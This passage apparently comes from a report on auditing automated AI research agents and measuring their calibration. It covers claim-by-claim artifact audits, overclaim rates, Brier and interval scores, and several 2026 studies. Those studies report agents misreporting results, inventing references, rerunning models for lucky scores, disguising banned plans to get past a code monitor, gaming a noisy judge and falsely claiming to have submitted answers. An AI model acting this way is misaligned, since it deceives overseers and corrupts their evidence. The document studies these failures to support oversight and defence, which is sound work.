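All these methods depend on knowing what the findings share, but Bowkis and colleagues expect some of the correlations to be unknown. An assessor can't account for a shared flaw that nobody has thought of. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues gave no point estimates in their review of DeepMind's case, partly because the evidence overlapped and because the probabilities would have been so subjective.

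A cautious assessor can still find out how much the unknown correlations matter. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend "what if" calculations, which work out the total for independent findings, for completely overlapping ones, and for cases in between. If the decision is the same in every case, the assessor doesn't need to determine the correlations. If a developer would deploy at 0.0004% but not at 2.4%, the assessor does need to determine them, and should use the higher figure until then.

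The assessor can also set aside some probability, q, for an unknown flaw that would make all the evidence worthless. The likelihood ratio then can't exceed 1 ÷ q, so a reader can work backwards from the final figure to see how small q must be. Going from 20% to 1% takes a ratio of about 25, which implies less than a 4% chance of such a flaw. Going from 20% to 0.1% implies less than a 0.4% chance, which is a bold claim in such a young field.

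The value of q is also a guess, and two assessors who put it at 2% and 10% will end up at about 0.5% and 2.4% from the same ten papers. But their disagreement is now explicit, and some evidence could bear on it. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them. If the second team often missed errors that affected many papers at once, a very low q would be hard to defend. Finding them all would be less informative, since the planted errors would be ones somebody had been able to imagine.

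When the assessor knows which assumption the papers share, the next experiment should test that assumption. If the result cut the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 5%, the probability of scheming would fall from 2.4% to 1.2%. Ten more papers that rely on the same assumption would leave the probability at 2.4%.

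## Checking each claim against the code, logs and data

Grading a finding, or combining it with others, only makes sense if the write-up accurately describes what the agent did. An artifact-based audit checks this by comparing each claim with the experiment's code, logs and data. The audit can show whether the agent had the evidence it reported, but not whether the claim is true, because even an accurately reported experiment can lead to a wrong conclusion.

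### What reviewers miss when they see only the paper

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, a May 2026 study, researchers at Cornell University measured how much difference the artifacts make to reviews. Three agents each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, for a total of 117. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the lenient service that also scored the FARS papers, read only the manuscripts. The three agents then reviewed every paper, including their own, with read-only access to the code, logs and results. Finally, two of the researchers checked each paper against its files.

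| Agent | Score from the paper alone (0–10) | Score with code and logs | Papers that don't match their artifacts | Papers with false references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% |

When reviewers saw only the manuscripts, Claude Code's papers scored about as well as the average human submission to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference (5.45 against 5.42). Every agent's scores fell when the reviewers could also open the files, and the researchers judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference.

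The two rounds used different reviewers with different instructions, so access to the files may explain only part of the drop. In roughly 44 of the 117 papers, the reported numbers or the described set-up differed from what was in the files. These mismatches are stronger evidence than the drop, because people confirmed them by hand.

A paper's polish can also hide problems. Kimi Code's papers on topics that need graphics processors, such as computer vision, scored 0.2 points higher than its other papers when the reviewer saw only the text, but 0.5 points lower when reviewers saw the files. The researchers suggest that in these well-established fields it is easier to make a paper look good but harder to run the experiments correctly.

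Even when reviewers have seen the files, their overall scores are a poor guide to accuracy. Codex's papers had by far the fewest mismatches but scored below Claude Code's in both rounds, probably in part because 41% of Codex's papers relied on experiments that were too small. An overall score mixes ambition with accuracy, so an auditor needs a separate verdict on each claim.

### The audit, step by step

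1. **Extract the claims.** List every claim in the write-up, including those in the abstract and captions. Split any sentence whose parts need different evidence.
2. **Link each claim to its artifacts.** A number needs a results file or a line in a log, a description of the method needs the code, and a comparison needs both sets of results.
3. **Rerun or recompute what you can.** Start with the cheap checks, such as recalculating an average from the raw answers. Then rerun the evaluation on the saved model. Retrain only for the claims that matter most.
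4. **Give a verdict.** Use one of the four in the table below.
5. **Compare the wording with the verdict.** If the claim says more than the verdict allows, it is an overclaim.

| Verdict | What the auditor found | What the write-up may say |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The artifacts back the claim at its full scope | The claim as written |
| Partly supported | The artifacts back a weaker or narrower claim | The weaker or narrower claim |
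| Unsupported | The artifacts contradict the claim, or the experiment behind it never ran | Nothing, or a correction |
| Uncheckable | Files are missing, or the auditor can't run them | That the claim is unverified, and what is missing |

Suppose the agent in the earlier experiment had written that its method "cuts deception by 12 points in language models". The logs contain a 12-point drop, but it is the best result from 30 variants on one model, and the drop was 6 points in the fresh test. The claim is partly supported, and the agent should replace it with the narrower claim.

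*FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewing system that follows similar steps. One paper it checked, about generating 3D city scenes from text, contained 116 checkable claims, including that users could control a scene's appearance with written instructions. The system ran the paper's code twice on the same scene, asking first for a university campus and then for an industrial district. Both times, the code sent the same description to the part that draws the textures. A model that had only the paper and the code's documentation had marked this claim as supported.

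A rerun counts as evidence in this system only if it uses the dataset, metric and model named in the claim. The system allows an auditor to correct a wrong file path or install a missing software package, but not to change the experiment. Otherwise the auditor could keep changing the code until it produced the reported number.

Yue and colleagues tested the system on 300 papers whose claims people had already labelled. It marked 6.8% of the faulty or doubtful claims as supported, compared with 15.3% for Codex with the same instructions and 29.6% for a single call to a model. The comparison may favour their system slightly, because the people who labelled the claims started from a list that its own software had extracted. When a language model chose the final verdicts from the same evidence, instead of a program with fixed rules, the system's error rate rose from 6.8% to 12.4%. An AI auditor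 should therefore gather and assess the evidence, but leave the final verdict to fixed rules.

Rerunning code often failed. Of 28 papers with code, 14 had at least one experiment that finished when rerun, and only eight yielded valid evidence for a claim. Even without reruns, the system wrongly supported only 8.0% of faulty claims in these papers, compared with 6.5% with reruns. A research agent's work should be easier to rerun, since a developer can require the agent to keep everything it used.

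### What an audit of 75 papers found

In *ScientistOne* (May 2026), Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues audited papers by five automated research systems, including their own. Each system wrote three papers on each of five computing problems, such as finding the cheapest way to copy data between cloud servers. All five systems used the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The audit had four checks. It reran each paper's program and compared the score with the reported one, and looked up every reference in academic databases. AI judges looked for programs that broke the task's rules and compared each paper's description of its method with the code. People confirmed every problem found by the first three checks and a sample of those found by the fourth.

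| System | Score reproduced | Program broke the rules | Invented references | Method matches code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

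Many of the wrong scores were real results that were misreported. In four papers, AI Scientist-v2 reported a score from a side experiment instead of the score of the program it submitted. One of these papers gave 25.39 for a program that scored 22.79. A DeepScientist paper treated a higher cost as better, so the worst result looked like the best.

Other failures had causes unrelated to overclaiming. Five of AutoResearchClaw's programs relied on helper files that were missing when the auditors ran them, and some scores varied randomly by 2–3%. An auditor who can't reproduce a number has to find out why before calling it an overclaim.

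Mismatches between method and code were the most common problem, affecting 36 of the 75 papers. AutoResearchClaw did worst because its paper-writing agent doesn't see how the final program works. The agent infers the method from information about the experiment and makes up names for algorithms. ScientistOne checks each claim before finishing a paper, but one of its papers still described an ordinary routing program that never called a language model as a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by one.

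Meng and colleagues designed both ScientistOne and the audit around the idea that every claim should trace back to its evidence, so the system's good results are unsurprising. They warn against comparing AI Scientist-v2 with the others on rule-breaking or matching code, since it was built for a different kind of task. The samples are also small, so even twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 22%.

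### Claims that nobody can check

*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why an auditor who can't find the evidence for a claim should call it "uncheckable" rather than false. The paper's system, XCIENTIST, keeps an evidence graph that links passages from earlier papers to methods, datasets and test conditions. It uses this graph to develop an idea and plan how to test it. The system records the source and proposed test for each part of the idea, so an auditor can trace that part into the code and then into the conclusion.

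These links matter because an agent may change its method partway through a project. In a traffic forecasting project, XCIENTIST was supposed to add a correction to an existing model, but its first version replaced the model, and a later version restored it. If the write-up had attributed the first version's results to the added correction, its conclusion would have been about a method that nobody had tested.

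Wang and colleagues checked claims by XCIENTIST and three other systems against their sources, code and experiments. With a fixed amount of effort, the auditors could not verify 7% of XCIENTIST's records, compared with 42% to 59% for the others. Confirmed mismatches were rare for all of them. An AI model with web access then searched further for evidence on the 198 unverified records:

| Result of the longer search | XCIENTIST | Other three systems |
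|---|---|---|
| Supported | 22 | 113 |
| Mismatch | 1 | 34 |
| Still unverified | 3 | 25 |

About two thirds of the unverified records had good support that was hard to find, but nearly a fifth were wrong. Treating them all as false would have been too harsh, and ignoring them would have missed 35 mismatches. People later reviewed 20 of the records and changed six verdicts to "supported", mostly after finding files that the AI auditor had not seen. The study doesn't show that the evidence graph caused XCIENTIST's better results, because the systems made different claims and kept different records.

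### Building the checks into the research

An audit is easier if the agent records the evidence for each claim as it works. ScientistOne attaches a log line to every sentence that contains a number, and a program checks that the number matches the log to within 5%. Of 639 numbers, 627 passed, and most of the 12 failures were false alarms, such as the program mistaking a chip's memory size for a result. The system is worse at catching vague wording than wrong numbers, and some of its papers called ordinary solutions "near-optimal".

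*ARIS* (Yang, Li and Li, 2026) divides the work into three audits. An AI reviewer first looks for faults in the evaluation code, such as reference answers that a model made up. The reviewer then compares each claim with the results and records a verdict in a ledger. A claim can't count as fully supported if its experiment failed the first audit. Finally, a new reviewer with no memory of the project checks the numbers in the paper being audited against the ledger and the raw files.

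The agent that did the work gives the reviewers the locations of the files rather than a summary. This avoids the problem in Trehan and Chopra's experiments, where the evaluating agent relied on the coding agent's optimistic reports. Yang and colleagues describe one overnight run in which the system removed unsupported claims over four rounds of review. This shows that the process can work, but it does not show how many bad claims the process misses.

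*From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) describes ARATest, which turns claims into small programs. For example, a paper claimed that one measure predicted accuracy better than another on four named datasets. The test compares the two measures on each dataset and reports a violation if the second predicts better on any of them. The second measure does predict better on a fifth dataset, but the claim excluded that dataset, so the test treats the result as a limit of the claim, not an error. An AI model can write the test, but only fixed code determines whether the claim passes.

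This method caught all 553 errors that the researchers had planted in tables, while two AI judges caught 342 and 319. But only 54 of 243 real claims could be turned into faithful tests with the evidence available. Of these, 32 held, eight failed and 14 were inconclusive. Two of the failures came from mistakes in published papers, which the papers' authors confirmed. Four came from errors in the AI-made records of the papers, so an auditor who finds a mismatch should check the original paper before concluding that it is wrong.

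### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Chen and colleagues built several of these checks into their August 2026 study of automated alignment researchers. For each of the study's ten alignment failures, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes, saw its score and the other agents' results, and tried again.

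Before training, agents had to write a short paper that covered the idea, earlier work, the training objective, the data and the settings, but no results. They couldn't change it after seeing their score.

Two AI monitors then read the code. One rejected any method that used benchmark data, or training data written by the research agent or a stronger model. The other compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the paper left out something needed to repeat the work. Any change to the code required a new approval, and the scoring server refused unapproved methods.

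Checking the method this early helps because the agent doesn't yet have a good score to defend and can't exaggerate results in a paper that contains none. But the frozen paper may still be wrong about why a method works, and neither a good score nor a match with the code would reveal the error.

The agents knew the names of the benchmarks they were optimising for but never saw the questions. They didn't know which other benchmark would test their methods at the end, and the operating system blocked their access to its data. Chen and colleagues used that hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further, so it was no longer a completely fresh test of those methods. They therefore also ran simulated conversations with the trained models, and didn't use those results to choose anything.

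The study compared its agents with 28 experienced researchers, who contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But each winning method had the highest of about 150 noisy scores, and the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result. The study acknowledges that this was not a direct comparison. Its opening summary, however, says only that the human methods "underperform the best AAR methods" (AARs are the automated researchers). An auditor would call that sentence partly supported, since the numbers are right but a reader would assume a fairer comparison.

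After each run, another monitor read the agents' full logs, including their reasoning, in sections. It rated each section for suspicion from 1 to 5, and a second model reviewed every log with a section rated 4 or higher. This process produced the study's 39 confirmed cases of cheating, 2.4% of the 1,601 methods:

| Type of cheating | Methods |
|---|---|
| Running the same model again in the hope of a lucky score | 26 |
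| Writing training data that imitated a benchmark | 10 |
| Disguising a banned plan to get it past the reviewer | 8 |

The rows add up to 44 because some methods involved more than one type. The study didn't report any of the 39 as its best method for a failure. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. If it caught half, the true figure would be about 5%. Chen and colleagues also note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

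In the most common type of cheating, an agent reruns a model to get a lucky score. The evidence is in the record of how many times the agent ran it. Comparing the paper with the code would not have exposed this, because both the code and the description of the method can be accurate.

### What the logs of a run can show

One alignment team compared its researchers' impressions of their automated runs with the logs. In each run, four to six Claude agents worked on a task, usually for about 16 hours, and submitted a couple of hundred results. The team also copied the agents' conversations partway through and asked the agents in the copies what they were trying to do.

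In a run that taught a model artificial concepts, the score rose steadily and the researcher thought the run had gone well. A closer look showed that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a rival's, another was tuning its method directly against the hidden test, and a third had submitted more than ten near-identical versions in the hope of a lucky score. None of this ruined the run, but a summary based on the final score would have left it all out.

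A second run had the opposite problem, because the agents reached the maximum score almost at once. Their task was to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. The score could no longer measure progress, so they invented harder tests and used them to find better methods. The team considers this by far the most successful of the three tasks, but had trouble confirming that because the agents had begun to describe their work in a private shorthand, which made the logs hard to audit.

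In the third task, agents had to gather evidence for a blog post, which an AI judge marked. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The agents had noticed that the judge's marks varied by chance and kept resubmitting the same text. When the team repeated the task, the researcher dismissed the new run as worthless too, but its logs recorded some real work, such as one agent starting to collect data from an online forum after a restart.

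These are three anecdotes, and the agents could have lied when the team questioned them. The record of what they submitted is harder to dispute, so an auditor should use an agent's answers mainly to decide which parts of the log to read.

### Measuring how often an agent overclaims

A developer who relies on an agent also needs to know how often it overclaims. Full audits take a lot of work. The 60 papers that Yue and colleagues labelled completely had about 120 claims each. An auditor can instead check a random sample of claims from many write-ups, as long as the agent doesn't choose the sample.

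The simple overclaim rate is the share of sampled claims that turn out to be overclaims. But "a large improvement" for a modest one matters less than a false headline result, so the auditor can give each overclaim a weight for its severity:

| Severity | Example | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | An adjective that is too strong | 0.1 |
| Moderate | A result from one model stated as a general fact | 0.5 |
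| Severe | A main result that the logs contradict | 1 |

The weighted overclaim rate is the sum of the overclaims' weights divided by the number of claims checked. Suppose an auditor checks 60 claims by each of two agents. The first makes six minor overclaims, so its simple rate is 10% and its weighted rate is 0.6 ÷ 60, or 1%. The second makes two severe ones, so both its rates are 3.3%. The second agent is more dangerous to rely on, although it overclaims less often.

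These weights are only a suggestion, and another auditor might count one severe overclaim as heavily as a hundred minor ones. The auditor should set the weights before starting and publish the counts at each level, so readers can apply their own weights.

A sample without overclaims is like a series of trials without misbehaviour, and the same formula shows what it can rule out. For 60 random claims:

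| True overclaim rate | Chance of finding none in 60 claims |
|---|---|
| 1% | 55% |
| 2% | 30% |
| 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.2% |

If the auditor finds no overclaims in a sample of 60, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. No weight is above 1, so the same limit applies to the weighted rate. One overclaim in the sample would raise the limit to nearly 8%. To lower the limit to 1%, the auditor would need a sample of about 300 claims with no overclaims.

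The limits are higher if the auditor misses some overclaims. An auditor who caught only 62%, as the better AI judge did with the planted table errors, could rule out only rates above about 8% after finding no overclaims in a sample of 60. Claims from the same write-up, like repeats of the same test scenario, add less information than independent ones, so it is better to sample a few claims from each of many write-ups.

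Auditors should keep uncheckable claims in the total, or an agent could lower its overclaim rate by losing files. If an auditor finds three overclaims and nine uncheckable claims among 60, the simple overclaim rate is between 5% and 20%, and the auditor should report both figures.

Checking a sample of claims can't reveal omissions, such as the repeated training runs missing from Sol's write-up in Epoch AI's test. To find omissions, an auditor has to list the runs in the logs and check that the write-up accounts for them.

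### Auditors that share the author's blind spots

Chen and colleagues used versions of Claude as the research agents, the monitors that approved the agents' code, the monitors that looked for cheating, and the model that held and judged the test conversations. If these models all make the same mistake about what counts as a fair experiment, every one of these checks could pass the same bad method.

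By default, ARIS uses a reviewer model from a different company than the agent that did the work. This is sensible, but models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Yang and colleagues say their overnight run doesn't show that such a reviewer is better. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, both kinds of AI review credited papers for honesty about negative results, but the human inspectors did not count that honesty as a strength.

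Asking the same judge several times doesn't solve the problem either. Meng and colleagues used five AI verdicts to decide whether a program had broken the rules. One DeepScientist program raised its score by rearranging the data in a forbidden way, but only two of the five verdicts flagged it, so the program counted as clean. Repeated votes reduce random errors, but if a judge usually misses a type of cheating, the majority will outvote the few verdicts that flag it.

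Fixed code, such as ARATest's, can check whether a table supports a claim without a model's blind spots. But a model may still choose the wrong numbers for the code to compare, and the code can't test many claims about mechanisms or causes. For those claims, a developer can test the auditor with planted errors, as in the exercise Bowkis and colleagues propose. The planted errors should include unsupported explanations and missing runs as well as wrong numbers, because an auditor that is good at finding one kind of error may be poor at finding another.

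People can catch some of what AI auditors miss, but their checks are imperfect too. In Yue and colleagues' study, reviewers working alone marked 54% of the claims they extracted as unverified. With the system's report, reviewers found 9.4 problems per paper in 25 minutes, compared with 5.6 in 96 minutes without it. But the report also directs their attention to problems the AI has already found. Reviewers should spend some of the time saved checking a random sample of the claims the AI auditor passed, since nobody else is likely to check those again.

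## Measuring whether an agent's stated confidence is calibrated

An audit can confirm that an agent ran the experiment it described, but this doesn't show whether the agent's probabilities are calibrated. To check figures such as the 93% in the worked experiment, a developer needs many claims for which the agent stated a probability and the answer was later found.

### Building a set of claims with known answers

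| Source of claims | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replications with new seeds or models | "A copy retrained with a new seed will also deceive less often." | The replication repeats any flaw in the benchmark |
| Hidden test results | "This method will close at least 30% of the gap on the hidden benchmark." | The result settles only a claim about scores |
| Studies finished after the agent's training data ends | "The study found that the method failed on larger models." | The agent may find the answer online |
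| Planted errors | "This code calculates the score that the paper describes." | The tester decides how many claims are false |

A replication can miss a real effect, so the agent should forecast the result of the replication, not whether the original claim is true. Someone else should run the replication, since an agent that tests its own forecasts could make them come true.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research completed after the agent's training data ends, and the agent must not be able to look up the results. In *SciPredict* (2026), models without web search predicted the outcomes of experiments from papers published after March 2025. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) shows how much search can matter. In its clearest case, a model's Brier score on questions about papers newer than its training data fell from 0.242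 to 0.016 when it could search the web, presumably because it found the papers. A perfect Brier score is 0, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. With search limited by date, the model scored 0.137. Unpublished results are safer. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes forecasts of 30 replications whose outcomes nobody had yet published.

Planting errors lets a tester check calibration quickly, but it makes the error rate artificial. If half the test claims contain an error but only a tenth of the agent's ordinary claims do, an agent that is well calibrated on ordinary work will look overconfident on the test. The tester should plant errors at a realistic rate or tell the agent the rate.

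Before anyone resolves a claim, the agent must file the claim's exact wording, the rule for deciding whether it held, and the probability the agent assigns to it, in a record that the agent can't edit. A vaguely worded claim may be impossible to score. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, had to set aside about 20% of the numerical forecasts they collected, typically because the analysts hadn't defined the event clearly enough to tell whether it had happened.

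The agent should also give a probability for every claim it makes, and the tester should choose at random which claims to resolve. Otherwise the agent could be careful only with the claims it expects someone to check. Missing answers have to count too. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scores a refusal the same as a random guess, because leaving refusals out would make models that refuse the hardest questions look better than they are.

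### Scores that reward honest probabilities

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)² over all the claims, where p is the probability the agent states for a claim, and y is 1 if the claim holds and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

The logarithmic score is the average of −ln(p) for claims that hold and −ln(1 − p) for claims that don't, where p is the agent's stated confidence. It penalizes false near-certainty much more than the Brier score does. When an agent gives 90% to a false claim, the Brier score is 0.81 and the logarithmic score is 2.3. At 99% they are 0.98 and 4.6, and at 100% they are 1 and infinity.

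The logarithmic score is therefore better for rare dangers. Suppose a model fails in 1% of cases and an agent puts the risk at 0.1%. Its expected Brier score is less than 1% worse than if it had said 1%, but its expected logarithmic score is 25% worse. However, if the agent states 0% or 100% and is wrong even once, its average logarithmic score becomes infinitely bad, so a tester may want to bar those two answers.

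Both scores are proper, which means that an agent gets its best expected score by stating what it believes. If it believes the probability is q but states p, its expected Brier score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The agent's statement affects only the last term, which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. Scoring by the average absolute gap between p and y would instead reward exaggeration, because an agent that believed a claim was 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%.

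Researchers often instead report the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed success rates. As *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes, an agent can get a perfect score of zero by stating the overall success rate as its confidence in every claim.

The Brier score also rewards an agent for separating good claims from bad ones, and a tester can split it to measure the two skills separately:

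Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

Uncertainty is r(1 − r), where r is the share of all claims that hold. It measures how hard the claims are to predict, and the agent can't change it. For the other two parts, the tester groups claims by stated probability. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's success rate and r. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and its success rate. Both averages give larger groups more weight.

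### Fifty claims at 90%

Suppose an agent gives 90% confidence to each of 50 claims and 38 of them are correct. A calibrated agent would average 45. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation is √(50 × 0.9 × 0.1), or 2.1 claims, so the shortfall of 7 is 3.3 standard deviations. A calibrated agent would do this badly about once in 300 such tests.

Its Brier score is (38 × 0.01 + 12 × 0.81) ÷ 50 = 0.202. If it had said 76% every time, the score would have been 0.182. The difference is exactly the calibration error, (0.90 − 0.76)². Neither version separates good claims from bad ones, so a third agent could do better than both with the same 50 claims:

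| Stated probabilities | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all 50 claims | 0.182 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.202 |
| 76% for all 50 claims | 0.182 | 0 | 0 | 0.182 |
| 90% for 30 claims (27 hold) and 55% for 20 (11 hold) | 0.182 | 0.029 | 0 | 0.153 |

The evidence against the first agent is weaker if its claims tend to fail together. If all 12 failures came from one faulty AI judge, the agent misjudged one thing, not twelve. When every pair of claims has a correlation of c, the standard deviation becomes √(50 × 0.9 × 0.1 × (1 + 49c)):

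| Correlation between claims | Standard deviation | Shortfall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 claims | 3.3 |
| 0.05 | 3.9 claims | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 5.2 claims | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 8.4 claims | 0.8 |

With a correlation of only 0.1, the 50 claims are equivalent to about eight or nine independent ones, and a shortfall of that size is unsurprising. The Brier score is still 0.202, but it is now weak evidence of how the agent will do on other claims. The tester should take claims from many projects with different benchmarks, judges and datasets.

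A tester needs more claims to detect a smaller calibration error. If only 80% of the claims an agent makes with 90% confidence are correct, the tester needs about 85 independent claims to have an 80% chance of detecting the error. If 85% are correct, the tester needs more than 300.

### Scoring ranges

Many findings are quantities, such as the size of a drop in deception, which an agent reports with a 95% range. The simplest check is coverage, the share of ranges that contain the true value, which should be about 95%. But an agent could get good coverage by making most of its ranges uselessly wide.

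The interval score prevents this. For a 95% range, the score is the width plus 40 times the distance by which the range misses the true value, if it misses. Suppose the true drop is 4 points. A range from −1 to 13 scores 14. A range from 5 to 7 is narrower but misses by 1 point, so it scores 2 + 40 = 42.

The factor of 40 makes the score proper. Extending one end of the range by a small amount adds that amount to the width, but reduces the penalty by 40 times as much whenever the truth lies beyond that end. Extending each end therefore improves the expected score until the truth has only a 1 in 40 (2.5%) chance of lying beyond it, which leaves a 95% chance that the range contains the truth.

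### SciResearch-Eval

*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) used this score to test whether agents notice that their tools are wrong. The benchmark simulates a routine laboratory problem in which a plate of unknown material is hot at the front and loses heat to the air at the back. The agent must estimate how easily heat flows through the plate, how much heat the plate stores and how fast it loses heat, and give a 95% range for each.

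The agent starts with data from one experiment and can design four more, choosing how hard to heat the plate, for how long, and where to put the thermometers. It also gets a simulator of a simple plate, which it fits to the data. In some tasks the simulator is too coarse or the data are uninformative. In others the simulator lacks some real physics, such as a glued joint inside the plate, heat escaping from the sides, or a material that conducts heat better when hot. In about 30% of tasks nothing is wrong, so an agent can't succeed by distrusting everything. The "real" plate is a more detailed simulation, so the researchers know the exact answers.

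A fit can look excellent even when the answer is wrong. In one task with a hidden joint, the simulator matched the data almost perfectly, but its conductivity value was 12% too low.

Weston and colleagues ran nine models three times on each of 93 tasks, at the providers' default settings. On tasks where nothing was wrong, each model's ranges contained the true value 88% to 100% of the time. The table gives the results for the 38 tasks with missing physics. The researchers calculated the interval score on a logarithmic scale, where about 0.01 is excellent and anything above 1 means the model was confidently wrong.

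| Model | Ranges that contain the truth | Interval score | Runs in which it identified the missing physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 0.020 | 89% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 0.037 | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 0.77 | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 0.75 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49% | 1.35 | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 1.39 | 3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38% | 1.43 | 14% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22% | 2.07 | 0% |
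| Muse Glimmer 30B | 20% | 1.76 | 0% |

Only Fable 5.2 and Astra were reliable, and they didn't achieve this by reporting wider ranges. Astra's typical error was about 0.2%, compared with 17% for Opus. Astra designed experiments in which the missing physics hardly mattered. For example, if the material conducts better when hot, gentle heating gives nearly the right answer even when the simulator leaves that effect out. In one such task, the true conductivity was 0.70. Astra added gentle experiments and reported 0.68 to 0.72. Opus heated the sample hard every time and reported 0.80 to 1.75, although a straight line through its two results would have given 0.71.

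Recognising the problem didn't guarantee a good range. When Opus correctly named the missing physics, its ranges contained the truth 77% of the time. Astra's ranges contained the truth 82% of the time even when it didn't name the missing physics. So a reviewer shouldn't raise an agent's grade just because its write-up has a good paragraph on limitations.

Warnings didn't help either. When Weston and colleagues told the three Claude 5.5 models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) that their ranges assumed the simulator was right and should be wider, coverage changed by no more than a percentage point. Describing Astra's strategy to the models made their interval scores 1.6 to 2.5 times better, and the improvement held on a second set of fresh tasks. But coverage rose by only 0 to 7 percentage points, because the ranges shrank as the estimates improved.

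More reasoning did help these three models. At its highest setting, Opus's coverage rose to 93% and its interval score was 23 times better, though it wrote more than 20 times as much. In 33 of its 198 runs at that setting, Opus reached the text limit without submitting an answer, and in 16 of those it stated that it had submitted one. Qwen wrote almost as much by default and still covered only 38%, so length alone isn't enough. Developers should therefore measure calibration at the reasoning setting they will use.

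The benchmark covers one branch of physics and has no human results for comparison. The ranking also partly reflects the default settings, under which Fable wrote about six times as much as Astra. When Fable was set to write a similar amount, its coverage was only 80%.

### Other tests from 2026

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, with a probability for each. The researchers dropped 13 that were already solved or faulty as written. By its stated probabilities, the model should have solved about 54 of the remaining 87, but it solved nine.

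The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by saying 50% for every problem. Saying 10% every time would have scored 0.093. Its probabilities were still somewhat informative. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. Khaitan and colleagues also report an AUC of 0.71, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

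The shortfall is about ten standard deviations if the problems are treated as independent. They weren't independent, since one argument solved two of them and another solved three, but a correlation of 0.1 between problems would still leave the shortfall at about three standard deviations. The overconfidence is real, but it was about work the model hadn't done yet. An agent could be far too optimistic about its plans and still judge its finished results well.

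Human researchers are also too optimistic about their own projects. According to *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, the leaders of medical trials gave their trials an average 60% chance of achieving the main result, and 43% of the trials did. They put the chance of finishing on time at 72%, but only 13% of the trials did.

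Models can also be underconfident. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models the results of related experiments and asked for the probability that a biological hypothesis was true, such as that a drug reduces the activity of a particular gene. Half the hypotheses were true. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUCs of about 0.74 and 0.75, but their probabilities were so low that their Brier scores were no better than if they had answered 50% every time.

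*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested agents that search for answers to questions. OpenAI's model was right about 82% of the time when it stated around 98% confidence. Across models from six companies, 72% of wrong answers were stated with over 80% confidence. The second figure is weaker evidence of miscalibration, because a calibrated model that is nearly always sure and nearly always right would also make most of its mistakes while sure.

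The direction of the error varies with the task, so a developer can't use an agent's record in mathematics or biology to correct its confidence in alignment findings. None of these studies asked agents for probabilities about alignment claims.

### The record of Canadian intelligence analysts

Mandel and Barnes did for intelligence what a developer would need to do for a research agent. They collected 1,514 forecasts that a Canadian intelligence unit had made between 2005 and 2011, each with a numerical probability, and had experts determine what happened. The Brier score was 0.074:

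0.240 (uncertainty) − 0.182 (discrimination) + 0.016 (calibration error) = 0.074

The analysts' forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than they predicted, and events they called unlikely happened less often.

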